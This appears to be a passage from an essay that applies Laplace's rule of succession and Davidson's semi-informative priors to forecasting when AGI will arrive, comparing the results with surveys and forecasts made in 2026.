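The result also depends on the doubling time, on which the sources disagree. According to the earlier post, publications grew by only 50% every five years between 1995 and 2010, which gives a 56% chance of AGI within ten years. Turchin estimates that the number of AI researchers grows about tenfold every decade, which gives a 90% chance. The result also depends on who counts as an observer. The post's author admitted that he did no actual work on AI and that the moment he asked the question was not really random. Monton and Kierland illustrate the problem with Gott's example of a wedding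 guest, who should not predict the length of the marriage from its first minute because the guest came to see the beginning. People who started to think about AGI because of recent progress did not arrive at a random moment either.

One reader argued that the post should conclude that the exponential growth of AI research will probably stop by 2035. AGI could end this growth, but so could a shortage of resources or the discovery of something more interesting to work on. If the number of new observers per year stopped rising today, it would take 22 years rather than ten to reach a 75% chance of AGI. Turchin notes that the world has only about 25 million programmers, which limits how long the number of researchers can keep multiplying.

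Turchin calls this part of his paper speculation, and his main claim is more modest than the LessWrong comment's. He argues that AI capable of causing a global catastrophe has about a 10% chance of arriving before 2030, and he also draws on hardware trends and expert surveys. The next section allows for the field's growth in another way, by treating each researcher-year as a trial, which doesn't assume that we are typical observers.

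Applying the five-year doubling again at the end of 2026 gives a 43% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, compared with 5% under Laplace's rule. The 43% does not depend on the 70 years without AGI and would be the same for a field that began in 1900. To believe the 43%, a forecaster needs evidence that the chance of success is doubling every five years, and growth in the number of people asking about AGI is weak evidence of that.

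## Where the estimate misleads and how to correct it

Laplace's rule and Gott's argument both suit a forecaster who knows only how long the wait has been. People in 1956 also knew that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, yet Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that AGI would arrive in 1957.

### The objection to the 50%

The first-trial probability is Davidson's term for the chance of success assigned to the first trial. If it is too high, the estimate will still be too high after seventy years of failure. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it has not arrived yet. A forecaster who expected a long project from the outset has a second reason for doubt, and should give a lower estimate after the same seventy failures.

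Nuño Sempere defended the rule in the comments on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (Davidson, 2021). He argued that a 50% chance of AGI in the first year may not have looked absurd at the time, because the Dartmouth group was "gloriously optimistic". Davidson doubted that the group would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year and over 90% within ten. The Dartmouth proposal supports that doubt, since it promised a significant advance on at least one problem, which is much less than AGI. Davidson also thought such estimates would have been too high, because even in a list of the best examples of fast technological progress he had found an average time of more than fifty years, and the list left out projects that failed. He still accepted the group's optimism as a reason for a somewhat higher first-trial probability.

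Sempere also suspected that Davidson had counted the same evidence twice, by lowering his estimate once because AGI is "highly ambitious" and again because decades of work have not produced it. He argued that those failures are how we know AGI is highly ambitious. Davidson replied that the description would have been fair in 1956, because AGI would automate nearly all labour. But he conceded that knowing about the failures might have influenced his choice of numbers, which would make his estimates too low.

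Davidson also compares the rule to guessing that a month-old building will stand for one more month, which is a bad guess because most buildings last far longer. Issawiki defends the guess only for someone who has never seen a building. They therefore disagree about whether anything we have seen resembles AGI closely enough to improve the estimate. No past technology is a close match, but many research fields have pursued difficult goals, and very few reached them within a year.

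### Davidson's correction

Davidson keeps the one imagined success that Laplace's rule adds to the record, but replaces the one imagined failure with M − 1 of them, which makes the first-trial probability 1/M. After N real failures, the chance of success next year is 1/(N+M). Multiplying the yearly chances of failure, as before, makes the intermediate terms cancel and gives

chance of AGI within h years = h/(N+M−1+h).

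Setting M = 2 gives Laplace's rule. A forecaster with M = 300 makes the same predictions as someone who uses Laplace's rule and has seen 298 more years of failure.

In a later post, Davidson gives the chance of AGI in the next year, after N years without it, as 1/(N+M+2). This cannot be right, because he defines the first-trial probability as 1/M, and the formula gives 1/(M+2) when N = 0. The correct formula is 1/(N+M). The error makes little difference in practice: for N = 70 and M = 100, it gives 1/172 instead of 1/170.

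| First-trial probability | Next year | Ten years | Fifty years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12.3% | 41.3% | 2097 |
| 1/50 | 0.8% | 7.8% | 29.6% | 2145 |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 22.8% | 2195 |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 11.9% | 2395 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 4.5% | 3095 |

To choose M, Davidson looks at four groups of comparable cases. He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has tried to build. The 11 successes he lists took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from this list, he puts the chance of AGI in the first century of research at 25%, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. A more optimistic reading, 50% within fifty years, gives about 1/50.

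The other groups give similar values. If history contains two developments as transformative as AGI would be, the first-trial probability should be below 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year. If scientists were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020, a first-trial probability above 1/100 would predict implausibly many successes in the next decade.

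Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. He settles on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. The ten-year chance varies sixfold across that range, so most of the uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from M.

The correction makes the start date and the trial length matter less. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises Davidson's estimate for 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Switching from yearly to monthly trials hardly changes the estimate, because the first-trial probability shrinks with the trial length. It falls from 1/300 to about 1/3,600, and the ten-year chance is still 2.6%.

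The failures also count against Laplace's rule. Under that rule, the probability of seventy failures in a row was about 1.4%, compared with 81% under the corrected rule with M = 300. Someone who had trusted both equally in 1956 should now give Laplace's rule a weight of only 1.7%. This doesn't show that 300 is the right value, since a larger M would have made the failures even more probable.

### The possibility that nobody can build AGI

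A student at Shlegeris's talk asked how the argument would differ for anything else. Shlegeris gave the example of someone summoning a demon next year, and said people had been trying for about 5,000 years. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of 1/5,002 for next year, which seems suitably small, but it also gives 2% for the next century, and the chance approaches 100% as the horizon grows.

Laplace's rule gives no weight to the possibility that a task is impossible, because its uniform prior assigns zero probability to any single success rate, including exactly zero. Davidson's corrected rule has the same problem. To fix it, a forecaster has to assign some probability to impossibility at the start and increase it after each failure. That starting probability should be large for summoning demons but smaller for AGI, because human brains show that general intelligence can exist and most experts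 think AGI is feasible in principle.

In his reply to Sempere, Davidson gave an example that starts with 20% on "impossible" and 80% on Laplace's rule. He reported that "impossible" had risen to 92% by 2020, leaving a 1.6% chance of AGI by 2036. Direct calculation gives slightly different figures. An impossible task is certain to fail 64 times, while Laplace's rule gives 64 failures a chance of 1/65. The probability of "impossible" is therefore

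0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/65) = 94%,

and the chance of AGI by 2036 is the remaining 6% times 19.8%, or 1.1%.

When Davidson replaced Laplace's rule with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the probability that AGI is impossible rose only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was 6.3%. Lowering the first-trial probability raised the forecast because it made 64 years without AGI unsurprising, and so weaker evidence that AGI is impossible. Under Laplace's rule, early success is so likely that those years of failure leave impossibility as almost the only explanation.

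| First-trial probability | "Impossible" at the end of 2026, from 20% in 1956 | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 95% | 0.7% |
| 1/50 | 38% | 4.8% |
| 1/100 | 30% | 3.9% |
| 1/300 | 24% | 2.0% |
| 1/1,000 | 21% | 0.7% |

For a forecaster who initially gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and counts each calendar year as a trial, the chance of AGI within ten years peaks at 5%, when the first-trial probability is about 1/35. The forecaster would need other evidence to justify a higher figure.

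### Does the chance of success stay constant?

Both rules assume that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. But AI research builds on earlier results and uses faster computers, so the real chance was surely lower in 1957 than it is now.

Davidson agrees that the assumption is false, but argues in an appendix that little depends on it. We can treat the rule as a way to spread probability over how long AGI will take. In his view, the result depends mainly on how hard AGI looked at the start, how much the failures should change our minds and how fast research is growing. Given the same answers to these questions, another method should produce a forecast within a factor of two of this one.

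He tested this with a model in which AGI requires several independent breakthroughs. The chance of AGI then starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly declines. When he kept the chance of success within the first hundred years at 25%, his estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and to 6.9% with a hundred. A model in which the steps had to come in order also stayed within a factor of about two after fifty years.

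The results are close because these models do not specify how many breakthroughs remain, and by 2020 there might have been only one. Knowing the number would change the forecast a lot. If three independent problems had each gone unsolved since 1956, Laplace's rule would give each a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, but only a 0.8% chance that all three would be.

Davidson admits that his argument is not conclusive. It also leaves out any reason to think that the coming decade is special. That is reasonable for someone who knows only the length of the record, but if the chance of success has been growing exponentially, Ord's result applies and we can learn very little from the length of the record.

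### Counting research instead of years

Counting work instead of time allows for growth. Shlegeris said that if each year of work by one researcher is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a median wait of ten years or less. The median comes when the total work has doubled. Davidson's preferred growth rate for AI research is 11% a year, based on the number of published papers. At that rate the total doubles in under seven years, and the chance of AGI within ten years is 65%.

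This is the same formula as in Turchin's argument, but it does not assume that we are typical observers. It has the same weakness, since with steady growth the median wait would still be seven years after a thousand years of failure.

Davidson therefore counts percentage increases, with each 1% rise in the total number of researcher-years as one trial. At 11% growth, the total has doubled about ten and a half times since 1956. If we count researcher-years, the next doubling contains as many trials as there have been so far, so Laplace's rule gives it a 50% chance of producing AGI. Counting percentage increases instead gives every doubling the same number of trials, which lowers that chance to about 9%.

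To justify percentages, Davidson uses a model from the economist Charles Jones,

dA/dt = δLA^φ,

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. When φ is below 1, as the evidence from other fields suggests, a 1% rise in total research always produces the same percentage rise in A. Davidson then assumes that each 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. This last step is a judgment, but it suits someone who does not know whether AGI needs ten times more research or ten thousand times more.

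We still have to choose a first-trial probability. Davidson assumes 1/300 a year is right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research. At 11% growth, each calendar year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 70 years since 1956 then count as 174 and the next ten as 25, so the ten-year chance is 25/(174+299+25), or 5.0%, instead of the 2.6% we get without this adjustment.

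He also tried counting each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. The table shows his estimates for AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020.

| One trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The computation estimates depend on spending forecasts. Davidson's forecasts for the cost of the largest training run in 2036 ranged from $100 million in his cautious case, an amount companies have already exceeded, to $100 billion in his aggressive case.

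He combined all three kinds of trial, gave a 10% probability to AGI being impossible, and reached a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He calculated that this would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025.

### Adding evidence of progress

None of these estimates uses what AI systems can do.

The simplest way to add such evidence is to use odds. Laplace's rule gives AGI a 10/81 (12.3%) chance of arriving in the next ten years, or odds of 10 to 71. We multiply these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if AGI were going to arrive within ten years than if it were not. If the ratio were 10, a value chosen only for illustration, the odds would become 100 to 71 and the chance would rise to 58%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the same ratio would raise the chance from 2.6% to 21%.

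Nobody has measured this likelihood ratio. To estimate it, we have to ask how often we would see the same progress if AGI were still far off. We also have to avoid counting evidence twice. If the rapid growth of research has already raised the starting estimate, it should not raise the ratio too.

Tests on long tasks are one possible source of evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR also reports that the abilities models need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

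Rapid improvement on the tasks tested is more likely if AGI is near, but it could also happen without carrying over to other work. The more plausible this second explanation seems, the smaller the likelihood ratio should be.

### Comparison with forecasts made in 2026

Most recent forecasts from people who study AI are much earlier than the rule's median of 2097, though they do not all concern the same event. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers working on AI safety and existential risk, the median answer for when AGI would become 50% likely was 2033. According to one commenter, that survey's definition used a 90% threshold, whereas the question in an earlier survey of AI researchers was about all tasks.

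Toby Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away. As an example of a longer forecast, Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

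For each of these dates, we can calculate the likelihood ratio needed to bring the odds of AGI by then to even. Laplace's rule gives odds of h to 71 that AGI arrives within h years, so the required ratio is 71/h. Starting from Davidson's 1/300, it is 369/h.

| Forecast | Median | Laplace's chance by then | Ratio needed from Laplace | Ratio needed from 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (survey) | 2033 | 9% | 10 | 53 |
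| Transformative AI (Ord) | 2038 | 14% | 6 | 31 |
| Full automation of remote work (Erdil) | 2045 | 21% | 4 | 19 |

These ratios are rough because the definitions differ from Davidson's. The survey also underrepresents people who expect AGI to take a century, since they are less likely to make a career of AI safety. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers found much later dates for full automation. The middle half of their individual medians ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120.

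Some people now dispute the premise that every trial has failed. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best existing AI systems should count as AGI. Ord sets the bar higher but agrees that whether AGI has arrived is already debatable. If the article is right, AGI is already here and the rule has nothing left to forecast. By Davidson's definition, however, 2026 still counts as a failure, because people still do many cognitive tasks better or more cheaply than AI.
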